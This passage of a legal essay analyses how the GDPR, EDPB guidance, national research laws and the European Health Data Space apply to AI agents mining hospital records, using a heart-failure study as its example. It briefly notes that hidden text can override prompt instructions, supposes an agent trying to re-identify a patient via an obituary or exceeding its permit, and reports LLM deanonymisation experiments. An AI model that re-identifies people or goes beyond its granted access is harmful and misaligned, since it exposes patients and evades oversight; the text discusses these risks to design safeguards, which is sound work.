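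The third step is the balancing test. The EDPB says that a controller can often give research significant weight against people's interests because it benefits society. How much weight this study deserves depends partly on its quality. A planned analysis with proper corrections for multiple testing could help cardiologists, while 1,200 uncorrected tests would produce dozens of false leads and so less benefit to weigh against the intrusion. The factors against the study include the sensitivity of the records, the 200,000 people involved, the fact that they spoke to their doctors in confidence, and the risk that a finding stigmatises psychiatric patients.

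Patients' reasonable expectations also count. Someone treated at a university hospital may well expect researchers to study old records, particularly on a disease they were treated for. Far fewer would expect software on a vendor's servers to link their antidepressant use to their heart health. Mentioning AI in the privacy notice would help, but a notice does not by itself create an expectation. The EDPB recommends asking organisations that represent the people concerned, and a single meeting with a heart patients' association could show whether its members would be surprised.

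Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. An impact assessment does not count because it is compulsory here. The hospital could count keeping patient-level records from the vendor, letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, or having an independent panel review the shortlist of hypotheses. It then weighs the remaining risk again. If no safeguard is enough, it must find another lawful basis.

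The study as the pipeline ran it would probably fail this balancing test, because the hospital did not know what the software would look for and so could not have weighed the effects on patients. With the bounded plan, the hospital could do the test once for a defined range of analyses on listed variables, and repeat it only if the agent proposed an analysis outside that range. Requiring 300 separate tests would be pointless. Letting the agent write its own balancing tests would be unwise, because the same model would be assessing how intrusive its own proposals are.

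### Research laws that lift the ban on health data

Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interest, so a private hospital that passes the balancing test still cannot use health data on that basis alone. Nor can a public hospital rely only on its research task. Without explicit consent, either hospital usually needs a research law under Article 9(2)(j). Such a law must be proportionate and provide specific safeguards for patients. Related exceptions cover laws on substantial public interest and on public health.

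The EDPB lists several national research laws as examples, though it has not analysed them. Their conditions vary in ways that matter for an automated pipeline:

- Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on health data without consent if the controller's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. This is harder to satisfy than the ordinary balancing test, where it is enough that the patient's interests do not override the controller's.
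- Denmark allows it for studies of significant importance to society, and bars later use of the data for anything but research or statistics.
- In Sweden, research on sensitive data needs approval under the Ethical Review Act, and the approval must concern a particular project or similarly defined research.
- Italy starts from consent for medical research. It makes exceptions, for example where informing patients would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and attaches conditions that include an ethics committee's approval.

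Machine-generated hypotheses are easiest to accommodate under the German and Danish conditions, which apply to the study as a whole. The hospital would still have to argue that an exploratory search is important enough, which is harder for "300 hypotheses about heart failure" than for one question with a known clinical use. Swedish law is the worst fit for an agent that runs freely, because approval covers a defined project and the agent can go beyond it within minutes. A controller may also have to add safeguards that the statute does not mention. The EDPB expects this when the processing creates risks that lawmakers did not foresee, and few of these laws were written with software that chooses its own variables in mind.

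Article 53(1)(e) of the European Health Data Space Regulation, a 2025 EU law on sharing health records, provides another exception, which covers scientific research in the health and care sectors. According to the EDPB, controllers whose Article 6 basis is legitimate interest can rely on it, so a private company could use both. The exception works through permits from public bodies, so it does not let a hospital freely use its own records. The rules on such reuse only start to apply in March 2029.

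### Posts that patients made public

An agent with web access might find that its hospital records contain little about symptoms at home and start collecting posts in which people with heart failure describe theirs. Article 9(2)(e) allows the use of health data that the person has "manifestly" made public. In C-252/21, a case about Meta, the Court of Justice required that the person had explicitly intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

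A post on an open blog by someone who campaigns under their own name about living with heart failure would very likely count as health data made public by the person it concerns, but a post in a support group that requires membership would not. A daughter's public message about her father's diagnosis would not count either, because he did not make it public himself. On social media, the EDPB expects researchers to check the platform's settings and confirm that posts become public only if the user actively chooses this. Its example is an institute studying young adults' wellbeing, which reviews the platform's policy and settings, pseudonymises the data it collects, and tells users through the platform that they can object.

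An agent can collect from fifty sites in the time the institute took to read one privacy policy, so the hospital would need an approved list of sources that someone has checked. If a person's posts mention water tablets and swollen ankles, and the agent labels that person as a probable heart-failure patient, it has created a diagnosis that the person never published. Making one fact public also does not permit the use of related data from other sources. In C-446/21, the Court held that Maximilian Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Facebook to use other data about it from elsewhere. The hospital would still need an Article 6 basis for using the posts, most likely legitimate interest if the hospital is private.

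### Data that reveal health indirectly

The invented diagnosis counts as health data because Article 9 covers information that can be inferred from data as well as information stated in them. C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court of Justice held that publishing the name, though it is not sensitive in itself, was processing of special category data because it can indicate the official's sexual orientation.

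C-21/23 (2024) applied the same reasoning to health. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor objected that he handled customers' health data without their consent. The Court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and the medicines they ordered were health data, even though no prescription was involved and the customer was only probably the person taking the medicine. The Advocate General had advised the Court that the orders allowed only speculative conclusions, since a customer may buy medicine for somebody else.

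A study that starts with supermarket purchases or step counts may need an Article 9 exception from the outset if its aim is to deduce who is ill. A risk score or predicted diagnosis that a pipeline produces is new health data about the patient, even if the prediction is wrong. Article 9 also covers the postcodes in the heart-failure example, though they are harmless on their own, because the study file lists each one with a patient's diagnoses.

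The judgments leave unclear how far the category of health data extends. Age, income and neighbourhood all correlate with disease, and if every such correlation were enough, hardly any personal data would fall outside the category. A sensible limit would depend on what the controller can realistically deduce about an individual. That limit would do little to help controllers here, because a pipeline that looks for predictors of disease is designed to find such connections.

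### One study, several national laws

Hospitals in Munich, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Milan can run the same query if they store records in the common format used by FastOMOP, but each must meet the legal conditions that apply in its own country. Article 9(4) lets member states add limits on the use of genetic, biometric and health data, including where the controller relies on consent or legitimate interest. In Germany, state hospital laws can add further conditions.

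The information policy think tank CIPL (2026) refers to "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation" in its response to the EDPB's draft. The law firm Stephenson Harwood similarly writes in *The European Data Protection Board Releases New Guidelines* (2026) that research institutions and trial sponsors face diverging approaches across member states.

Suppose the heart-failure pipeline ran across all four cities and found that patients on antipsychotics had more heart failure. To follow this up, the Munich hospital would have to show that its interest in doing so substantially outweighed the patients' interests. The Stockholm hospital would have to check whether its ethics approval covered the new question, and the Milan hospital would have to check whether its consent exemption covered it. The agent could write a single query in seconds, but the partners could not lawfully send it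 to every site until each hospital had resolved its own legal question.

Partners can apply the strictest rules everywhere, which is simple but makes them all wait for the slowest approval. Alternatively, they can give the software a separate list of permitted questions and variables for each site and accept that some results will cover only two or three countries. The second option suits an automated pipeline better, but if the Swedish data are missing from every analysis of psychiatric drugs, for example, the combined result no longer describes the population the partners set out to study.

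### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's November 2025 proposal included two new provisions on AI. Article 88c would let controllers rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. As William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) explains, controllers would have to document the three-step test, adopt safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object. Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data that end up in AI systems or their training sets against the developer's wishes.

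The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for Article 88c and asked for clearer limits on the sensitive-data exception, but supported proposals on legitimate interest in scientific research, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states initially went further. Their compromise text of April 2026 rejected Article 88c outright, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported, and the Council presidency suggested limiting the sensitive-data exception to "incidental and residual" processing.

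The Council's October mandate brings back legitimate interest as a lawful basis for AI, in Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the balancing test remains, and safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any lawful basis. Sensitive data would be allowed only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate.

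| Issue | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c, with a documented three-step test | Article 88bis, with the balancing test kept |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The GDPR's existing right under Article 21, on any lawful basis |
| Sensitive data in AI | Exception for unwanted data that remain in the system or its training data | Only incidental and residual data, with a duty to delete or contain them |

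The privacy group noyb, by contrast, argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would automatically presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses AI, and that its references to safeguards add nothing because those duties apply anyway. Repeating existing duties does give people little new protection, but Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test, so a provision that relies on it would not obviously remove the test. The Parliament could settle the dispute by stating expressly that the test applies.

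Neither version would help the heart-failure study much. A public hospital still could not use legitimate interest for its own tasks, and a private one can already use it for research. The sensitive-data exception would not help either, because the pipeline collects health data deliberately. It could help the vendor if stray health details remained in the language model's training data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this exception from Article 4a of the AI Act, which concerns the deliberate use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a would fit better if a hospital built a heart-failure prediction tool and wanted to test whether it was equally accurate across ethnic groups.

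### Choosing a combination

A public university hospital will usually do best to rely on a public interest task and a national research law, since both apply to the research itself and neither requires the hospital to foresee a hypothesis. A private hospital will more often combine legitimate interest with a research law, or ask for explicit consent where national law requires it. The table lists the Article 6 bases first, then the Article 9 exceptions.

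| Basis or exception | What it needs | Where automation strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | A free choice about a stated purpose or area of research, with extra safeguards if it is broad | An agent can leave the area of research within minutes |
| Legal obligation, Article 6(1)(c) | A law that requires the processing | Laws on keeping records do not require anyone to explore them |
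| Public interest task, Article 6(1)(e) | A law that gives the controller a research task | The hospital must explain why its task requires variables that software chose |
| Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) | A real interest, necessity and a favourable balance; not available to public authorities for their tasks | Nobody can weigh the effects of an open-ended search in advance |
| Explicit consent, Article 9(2)(a) | An express statement that covers the health data | Patients may not expect the links that the software looks for |
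| Research law, Article 9(2)(j) | An EU or national law with specific safeguards | Approval for a defined project may not cover a new hypothesis, and conditions differ by country |
| Health Data Space, Article 53(1)(e) | A permit for health research, under rules that apply from March 2029 | The permit fixes the purpose before the agent has explored the data |
| Data manifestly made public, Article 9(2)(e) | A clear choice by the person to publish | An agent collects posts faster than anyone can check the settings, and infers facts that nobody published |

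## Choosing which patient data to open

Even with a clear purpose and a lawful basis, the heart-failure hospital may use only patient data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR). The pipeline requested 40 variables because each might have improved its predictions. Nobody at the hospital asked whether the study needed all of them, in full detail, for all 200,000 patients.

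Article 25 requires the controller to build in data minimisation when it chooses how to process the data, and to keep applying it while the processing runs. By default, its systems may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This applies to the amount of data, the extent of their use, how long the controller keeps them and who can access them. A hospital reverses this default if it connects an agent to the whole database and tells it to take only what it needs. The agent should start with no patient records and gain access to them as the study justifies it.

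### What the hospital decides in the research plan

In its draft Guidelines on research, the EDPB expects controllers to determine which data are strictly necessary. They should choose the format of the data when they draw up a research plan or set up a database, as part of the risk analysis or impact assessment. They should prefer anonymous data, then pseudonymised data, and may use directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate.

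Anonymous data would not work for the heart-failure study because the software has to follow each patient over several years to see whether a prescription came before the diagnosis. The EDPB gives this kind of analysis as a reason for using pseudonymised data. The study does not need names or addresses.

The EDPB relies on C-175/20, a 2022 judgment about the Latvian tax authority. The authority had demanded that an online advertising company supply data on car adverts every month, with no end date. The Court of Justice held that a controller may not collect personal data in a general and undifferentiated way, even for a task in the public interest. The authority had to consider whether it could target particular adverts and how long it needed the data. Giving an agent permanent access to a whole hospital database could be criticised on the same grounds.

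The EDPB does not say that the list of variables must stay fixed once the plan is written. The plan could contain a procedure for adding variables instead of a final list, if the hospital decides whether each new variable is necessary before opening it. That reading suits exploratory research, but the procedure then matters as much as the list would have.

### Whether discovery makes everything necessary

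A hospital could argue that this study needs the whole database. The study's purpose is to find predictors that nobody suspects, and only the analysis can show which variables those are. Leaving any variable out might therefore defeat that purpose.

Genetics offers some support for this argument. Researchers used to test genes they had reason to suspect, and many of the links they reported did not hold up. Genome-wide scans, which use very strict significance thresholds, have been more reliable. Article 5's requirement that data be "adequate" also supports the argument, because a study with too little data can give misleading results. If people who take antidepressants smoke more, for example, researchers without smoking data could blame the drugs for damage that cigarettes caused.

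Taken to its conclusion, though, the argument would justify opening any database for any exploratory study, so minimisation would stop limiting the research that uses the most data. This is hard to reconcile with C-175/20. The argument also treats data that might be useful as necessary. Nobody can prove in advance that a variable will predict heart failure, but a researcher can usually say why it might. For example, some psychiatric drugs are known to harm the heart, so researchers already have a reason to open prescription records. They would need a different reason to open a patient's postcode or a therapist's notes.

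Genome scans meet this standard better than open-ended searches because their breadth has a justification and researchers fix the disease, patient group and method beforehand. By analogy, a hospital could defend scanning all prescribed drugs for effects on the heart, but that defence would not justify searching the rest of its records.

The hospital can also open a variable only in part, contrary to the argument's assumption. The AEPD applies minimisation to each operation as well as to the processing as a whole. In its example of an agent that answers emails, checking a message's syntax does not require the recipient's name, while sending the message requires the name but no analysis of the content. A research agent can write and test code without seeing any patient data, and it needs only a count to check whether a variable has enough entries to be usable. Very few steps need every variable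 for every patient at once.

The AEPD also says that agents should not rely on "brute force" data volume to be effective. An agent whose only goal is a better prediction will do this by default, because extra variables rarely seem to make the prediction worse. The hospital therefore has to specify when the agent should stop adding data.

If the agent must give reasons for the data it opens, it will miss some predictors that nobody had grounds to suspect. One compromise is a coarse scan, in which ordinary software tests a wider set of variables on a random tenth of the patients and gives the agent only a list of those worth a closer look. The scan would expose far less than opening everything, but it would still process the health data of 20,000 people, so it needs its own justification in the plan.

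### Opening the data in stages

Staged access starts with a catalogue of the data. The AEPD recommends that organisations label each file or field with details such as its source, quality, age and conditions of use. A hospital could tag blood pressure as routine, psychiatric prescriptions as especially sensitive and postcode as a location. Free text is harder to label because a discharge letter may mention a patient's divorce or a relative's illness. The AEPD suggests processing such sources first to extract what the task needs and remove other personal data.

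The agent then sees only the catalogue. It can use the literature to decide which data it needs, and write code against the list of variables. It could also run that code on synthetic records, which are artificial data that imitate the statistical patterns of real records. Such a test might have exposed the error that silently excluded every patient from the Taichung hypertension study. But synthetic data are not always anonymous, as Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues (2026) point out in *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation*. If the records reproduce unusual patients too closely, they may still be personal data. Generating them from patient records is also processing under the GDPR. Crude invented values are safer and good enough for finding most coding errors.

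Next, the agent requests named variables and gives a reason for each. Brinkmann and colleagues divide minimisation into five dimensions, "who", "what", "when", "where" and "how", which would be useful headings for the request form. In the heart-failure study, a request for "prescriptions" would leave all five unspecified. A more specific request might cover adults with no earlier heart disease, the class of each antidepressant they took, the five years before diagnosis, one hospital site, and pseudonymised records that the agent can query but not copy.

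A rule or a person then decides whether to grant the request. Rules work well for routine variables that the plan already lists, but a person should decide on sensitive or unexpected ones. The reviewer cannot rely on how convincing the reason sounds, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any variable. The reviewer should instead ask what the study would lose without the variable and whether a less detailed version would be enough. The hospital could also require the agent to cite published evidence and could refuse any request justified only by better prediction.

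Approval can become a formality. A tired cardiologist who receives 40 requests on a Saturday evening will probably approve them all. The AEPD calls for regular audits of whether human supervision is effective. One simple measure is how often reviewers refuse or narrow a request. A rate of zero is a good reason to check, though it might mean that the agent requests only the data it needs.

The database has to enforce the decision. An instruction in the prompt is a weak barrier because the model can misread it, or text hidden in a document can override it. Nannini and colleagues therefore want limits on an agent's privileges to sit outside the generative model. For example, the agent's database account would have no permission to read the psychiatric tables until someone granted it. The hospital can also shorten the agent's list of permitted services during the run. An agent that has finished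 its literature search does not need web access while it works on patient records. The AEPD also suggests filters that check data in transit for unnecessary sensitive information.

Finally, the agent's account loses access when the approved analysis ends, and the hospital deletes any extracts it no longer needs. The AEPD suggests strict retention periods for each component and the option of switching off persistent memory for high-risk subtasks. The psychiatric analysis would be an obvious case for switching it off.

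The agent can make a new request after seeing its results. In the Taichung study, the medication audit concerned only 1.4% of the patients. Under staged access, the agent would have requested one class of drug for only those patients, and its reason for the request would have been easy to judge.

### The 40 variables

Suppose the 40 variables in the heart-failure example fall into the groups below. The decisions shown are defensible, but another hospital could reasonably make some of them differently.

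| Variables | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, and the type and date of heart-failure diagnosis | 4 | Open at the start, with age in five-year bands |
| Known risk factors, such as blood pressure, diabetes and smoking | 14 | Open at the start |
| Heart drugs and other common medicines | 8 | Open by rule after a reasoned request, as drug class and starting month |
| Other diagnoses | 6 | Open in broad groups if a researcher approves |
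| Psychiatric prescriptions | 4 | Open as drug class, for a limited group of patients, after approval by a researcher and the ethics committee |
| Postcode | 1 | Refuse, but offer a deprivation band if the analysis has to adjust for poverty |
| Free-text notes | 3 | Refuse |

The agent would start with 18 variables instead of 40, and 10 of the other 22 would need a person's approval. The hospital can also limit how many patients' psychiatric prescriptions it opens, and it can calculate the trade-off.

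If 10,000 of the 200,000 patients have heart failure, there are 19 patients without it for each patient with it. Instead of using all of them, the study could pick four comparison patients for each case, matched on age and sex, and open the prescriptions of only 50,000 people. For a drug with little or no effect, the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to 1 + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of comparison patients per case. Reducing *m* from 19 to four raises this factor from 1.05 to 1.25, which makes the confidence interval about 9% wider, but the study does not open the psychiatric prescriptions of the other 150,000 people.

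A hospital would struggle to argue that it needs the extra 9% for a common drug, but it might have a case for more comparison patients if the drug is rare and the estimate is already imprecise. The pipeline can do this calculation in seconds, so the plan could require it with every request for sensitive data.

### Permits under the European Health Data Space

So far, the hospital has made these decisions itself. The European Health Data Space Regulation, (EU) 2025/327, will give many of them to public authorities called health data access bodies. When an access body has approved a research project, hospitals and most other holders of health data will have to make records available for it. The heart-failure hospital would mainly use the system to study other hospitals' records. The Regulation can also supply the Article 9 exception, but the applicant must still show an Article 6 basis.

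A project starts with an application, which must:

- name the people who would have access
- explain the intended use and its expected benefit
- describe the data requested, including their time range and sources
- say why anonymous data would not be enough, if the applicant wants pseudonymised data
- set out the safeguards, the period of use, and the tools and computing resources.

The access body checks that the data are necessary and proportionate for the stated purpose and that the applicant has suitable qualifications. If it approves the application, it issues a permit that specifies the data, the purpose, the authorised people, the duration and the available tools. The body may also add specific conditions. A permit lasts only as long as the purpose requires, up to 10 years, and can be extended once by up to 10 more. The body must delete the data from the secure environment within six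 months of the permit's expiry.

Scientific research related to health or care can be a permitted purpose if it contributes to public health or ensures high-quality and safe care, medicines or medical devices. Such research can include product development and training algorithms. Other permitted purposes include education, improving care and, for public bodies only, official statistics and policymaking. The Regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people, to set insurance premiums, or for advertising. An insurer that wanted individual risk scores from the heart-failure study would therefore face this ban as well as the GDPR's compatibility test.

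Researchers work on the data only inside a secure processing environment, and patients can opt out of this use of their records. TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project preparing guidance for the Health Data Space, has published minimum requirements for these environments. The requirements are meant to inform the Commission's rules but are not binding.

The process is slow for an agent. The access body has three months to decide, the data holder has three months to deliver the data, and the access body then has two months to open it, so the normal limits total eight months. Extensions can take that to 14 months or more. If a table of statistics can answer the question, an applicant can submit a simpler health data request and receive anonymous figures without access to any records. The body has three months to assess a request and should, where possible, reply within three more.

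Most of the rules on research access apply from 26 March 2029. For genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data, research cohorts, and data on social and behavioural influences on health, they apply from 26 March 2031. A study that needs social data to adjust for poverty might therefore have to wait two years longer than one that uses only hospital records. There was no sign of a postponement by early December 2026.

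By 26 March 2027, member states must name their access bodies and the Commission must adopt application templates and detailed security rules. The Commission published a draft regulation on the cross-border infrastructure on 1 September 2026, with comments open until 29 September, according to *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law.

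### Hypotheses the permit does not mention

A permit has to describe its purpose in detail, but the Regulation does not require a list of hypotheses. A permit to study which prescribed drugs and existing illnesses predict a first diagnosis of heart failure could probably cover all 300 hypotheses, as long as they can be tested with the listed data. If the agent needs a new table, or switches from studying heart failure to studying dementia, the researchers must request an amendment. The Regulation sets no deadline for deciding on such a request.

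That delay gives applicants a reason to ask for too much data at the start. A research team that expects to wait months for psychiatric prescriptions will be tempted to include them in its first application in case it needs them. Access bodies can refuse, but it is difficult to decide how detailed the data should be, and TEHDAS2 lists better tools for that decision among the unsolved problems.

The access body could reduce the pressure by approving a wider list of variables on condition that the environment opens them in stages. The 18 basic variables would be available on the first day, and psychiatric prescriptions only after a reason was documented and a named researcher approved. The power to add specific conditions to a permit seems broad enough to allow this, though no access body has yet applied the rules. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating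 to the secondary use* describes the Regulation's new concepts as "ambiguously defined" and its governance as untested, so practice may differ between countries.

### Access rules written for people

An agent cannot be an authorised user, because the Regulation restricts access to the natural persons listed in the permit, each of whom must have an individual identity and confidential means of access. But the application also describes the tools the project needs, and the permit lists those available in the environment. An agent is therefore most naturally read as a tool, which an authorised researcher may run if the permit allows it. A Dutch Ministry of Health document on the Netherlands' future access body similarly describes an environment open only to approved users and tools.

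This reading does not settle how the agent should log in. If it uses the researcher's password, the access is hardly confidential, and the logs will not show which queries a person made. A separate technical account tied to one named researcher would distinguish the agent's queries from the researcher's. The Regulation does not mention such accounts, so the Commission could sensibly cover them in its security rules.

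The language model would generally have to run inside the environment, because data users may not make patient data available to third parties that the permit does not mention and may take only non-personal data out of it. CARIS, which reached its model over the internet, could comply only if everything it sent to the model was anonymous and had passed the access body's checks. The Taichung team's locally run model would be much easier to approve.

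The data user is the controller for processing in the environment under the permit, and the access body acts as its processor. The research organisation is therefore responsible if an agent goes beyond the permit. The access body can revoke the permit, stop the processing and exclude the organisation for up to five years. Using data outside the permit can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles for prohibited uses, for taking personal data out of the environment, and for identifying or trying to identify patients.

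The ban on attempted re-identification matters for agents that solve problems on their own initiative. If a date of death were missing, an agent might try to find it by matching a patient's age, town and rare illness with a published obituary. Even if the purpose were only to clean the data, the access body could treat this as an attempt to re-identify the patient. Denying the agent web access would prevent this particular mistake.

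### Two British data holders and AI tools

Researchers who use large health databases already work under rules on AI. Two British data holders approach the same risk differently. Both operate under the UK's version of the GDPR, so their rules are not interpretations of EU law. An EU hospital that used their data would still have to comply with the EU GDPR for its own processing.

UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on more than 500,000 volunteers, supports the use of AI, but its policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers to feed participant-level data into publicly available generative AI models, directly or indirectly. The ban also covers inadvertent disclosure, such as posting the data on a public code repository. The policy addresses publicly available models, so a team that wanted to use a private model on a company's servers would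 have to check its access agreement.

Researchers may share a model trained on UK Biobank data unless it can reproduce participants' data, generate equivalent synthetic records, or otherwise substitute for access to the database. They must also return the model's learned parameters.

In April 2026, UK Biobank found de-identified patient-level data from its research platform for sale on Chinese e-commerce websites, as BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reported. UK Biobank paused access, and an investigation led to nine recommendations on security and incident reporting. The report does not attribute the leak to AI, but an AI agent that can export files can repeat a person's mistake or misconduct many times in one run.

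Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to check new code files with the biobank's audit tool before posting them on GitHub. A pipeline that publishes its code automatically would need to include that check.

UK LLC, which links long-running British population studies to other records in a secure research environment, is much stricter. Under its policy of 21 May 2026, researchers may not bring pre-trained or partly trained models into the environment, and no AI model may leave it. They may still use AI methods inside if these are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe. The policy rules out bringing in any agent built on a language model, because such agents depend on pre-trained models. An agent outside the environment could perhaps use the documentation to write code for a researcher to run on the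 records.

UK LLC also warns, on a policy page about AI models, that the models can predict many medical outcomes beyond those in an approved project. It requires the models' development and analysis to stay within the scope of the original application, and its data team audits projects and outputs to check. This is close to what a Health Data Space permit will require, except that UK LLC's auditors examine work by researchers whose software cannot choose the next research question.

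## Running many analyses without exposing patients

Staged access limits which records the heart-failure pipeline can read, but the software still runs 1,200 analyses on them in a weekend, and the results go to the agent, the vendor's servers and a draft paper. A recipient has duties under the GDPR only if it receives personal data, and the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

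### Who could identify a patient

The hospital keeps the key to its pseudonymised records, so for the hospital they are personal data. Whether they are personal data for anyone else depends on the test in Recital 26 GDPR. People are identifiable if the controller or somebody else has means of identifying them that are "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology.

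The Court of Justice applied a nearly identical test in C-413/23 P, *EDPS v SRB*, on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with code numbers instead of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

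Pseudonymisation can prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone, and the data are then not personal for them, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Court rejected the Supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone as long as the key exists somewhere. In the full judgment, published by Lexploria, it set two conditions. Deloitte had to be unable to undo the pseudonymisation while it controlled the comments, and the pseudonymisation had to stop it from identifying the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data.

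The Supervisor still won the appeal, because the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone. It added that if an organisation passes coded data to someone who can link them to people, the data are personal for the recipient and indirectly for the sender too.

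The EDPB, which had supported the Supervisor, has since adapted its guidance. Its January 2025 draft on pseudonymisation treated data as personal if the controller "or someone else" could link them to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, instead assess whether data are personal for each organisation that might hold them. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the text could still change.

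The draft makes an exception for processors, which must assess the data from the controller's perspective. The vendor that hosts the heart-failure pipeline is therefore processing personal data even if it has no key and could not identify any patient. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing its processing. An independent institute that receives the same records for its own research assesses them by its own ability to identify patients. It might conclude that they are anonymous, while the hospital that sent them would still have to comply with the GDPR.

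That institute would need good evidence. The EDPB accepts that a legal ban on re-identification can make it unlikely if people actually obey the law, but it does not give a contractual ban the same weight. It also cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, since people can identify someone by accident. One identifiable patient makes the whole dataset personal data unless the holder handles that patient's record separately. The EDPB presumes that genetic profiles are personal data and allows exceptions only after a thorough analysis, so a study like the Taichung genome scan could hardly claim to use anonymous records.

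### The dispute over the definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have put a version of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Basing the test on the organisation's own ability to identify people is close to the judgment. Disregarding later recipients is harder to reconcile with it, because the Court treats coded data as personal for the sender too if the recipient can identify people.

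Lawyers at White & Case (2026) expected the change to give some businesses stronger arguments that the GDPR did not apply to them. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White).

The member states' October mandate keeps the existing definition of personal data but would clarify when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). EDRi noted that an earlier Council draft had also removed the Commission's proposed powers to make rules on pseudonymisation. Unless the Parliament revives the proposal, hospitals will have to keep asking who could link the data to patients.

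### How agents change the test

The means "reasonably likely" to be used for re-identification change with technology. The EDPB notes that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Finding and combining the additional information about people has been harder, but the EDPB expects AI agents to make this easier, at least for public sources. A dataset that was anonymous when a hospital released it can therefore become personal data again without anyone changing it. The EDPB recommends that organisations periodically reassess the re-identification risk.

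An agent with web access could also make such a link by accident, as in the example of the missing date of death. The hospital should therefore assess what its own agent could find out, as well as what an outsider could.

In the heart-failure example, a few details can be enough to single out a patient. Suppose someone knows a patient's sex, year of birth and postcode district. With two sexes, 80 birth years and 100 districts, there are 2 × 80 × 100 = 16,000 combinations, so the 200,000 patients average 12.5 per combination. If that person also knows the month of admission in a 60-month period, there are 960,000 combinations, almost five for every patient.

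If patients are spread evenly at random across the combinations, the chance that a patient's combination is unique is roughly e^(−*N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of patients and *K* the number of combinations. For the 960,000 combinations, this is e^(−0.208), or about 81%. The last two rows of the table use less detailed data.

| Details known | Combinations | Patients per combination | Patients who are unique, if evenly spread |
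|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, birth year, postcode district | 16,000 | 12.5 | Under 0.001% |
| The same, plus admission month | 960,000 | 0.21 | 81% |
| Sex, five-year age band, one of five deprivation bands, admission year | 800 | 250 | Practically none |
| The same, plus ten yes-or-no diagnoses | 819,200 | 0.24 | 78% |

Real patients are not evenly spread. This makes more people unique in the first row, such as a 98-year-old in a rural district, but fewer in the second and fourth rows, because admissions and illnesses cluster. Even so, replacing postcodes and dates with broad bands does not make a detailed medical record anonymous, because the diagnoses distinguish patients.

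To identify a patient from a unique record, someone must already know these details about the patient, and it helps to know that the patient is in the dataset. The EDPB asks whether a record is unique, whether anyone can link it to other data, and whether anyone can infer something specific and meaningful about an individual from it. The data are anonymous if the answer to all three questions is no, and need further analysis otherwise.

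In one of its examples, a research institute with strong security concludes that patients' friends and relatives, who could identify the people in its table, are very unlikely ever to obtain it. The heart-failure hospital could make a similar argument about a file that never leaves its servers, but not about one that it publishes with the paper.

### Experiments with language models

Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested the risk on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released publicly without the interviewees' names. The interviewees were scientists discussing how they used AI. Using widely available language models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

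*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports larger tests on data for which the correct matches were already known, such as accounts on the forum Hacker News paired with LinkedIn profiles. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

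Both experiments used text that people had written or spoken about their own work and interests. The results have little bearing on columns of blood-pressure readings, but they are more relevant to discharge letters and therapists' notes, which are full of occupations, family events and places. They therefore support the decision to keep free text away from the agent.

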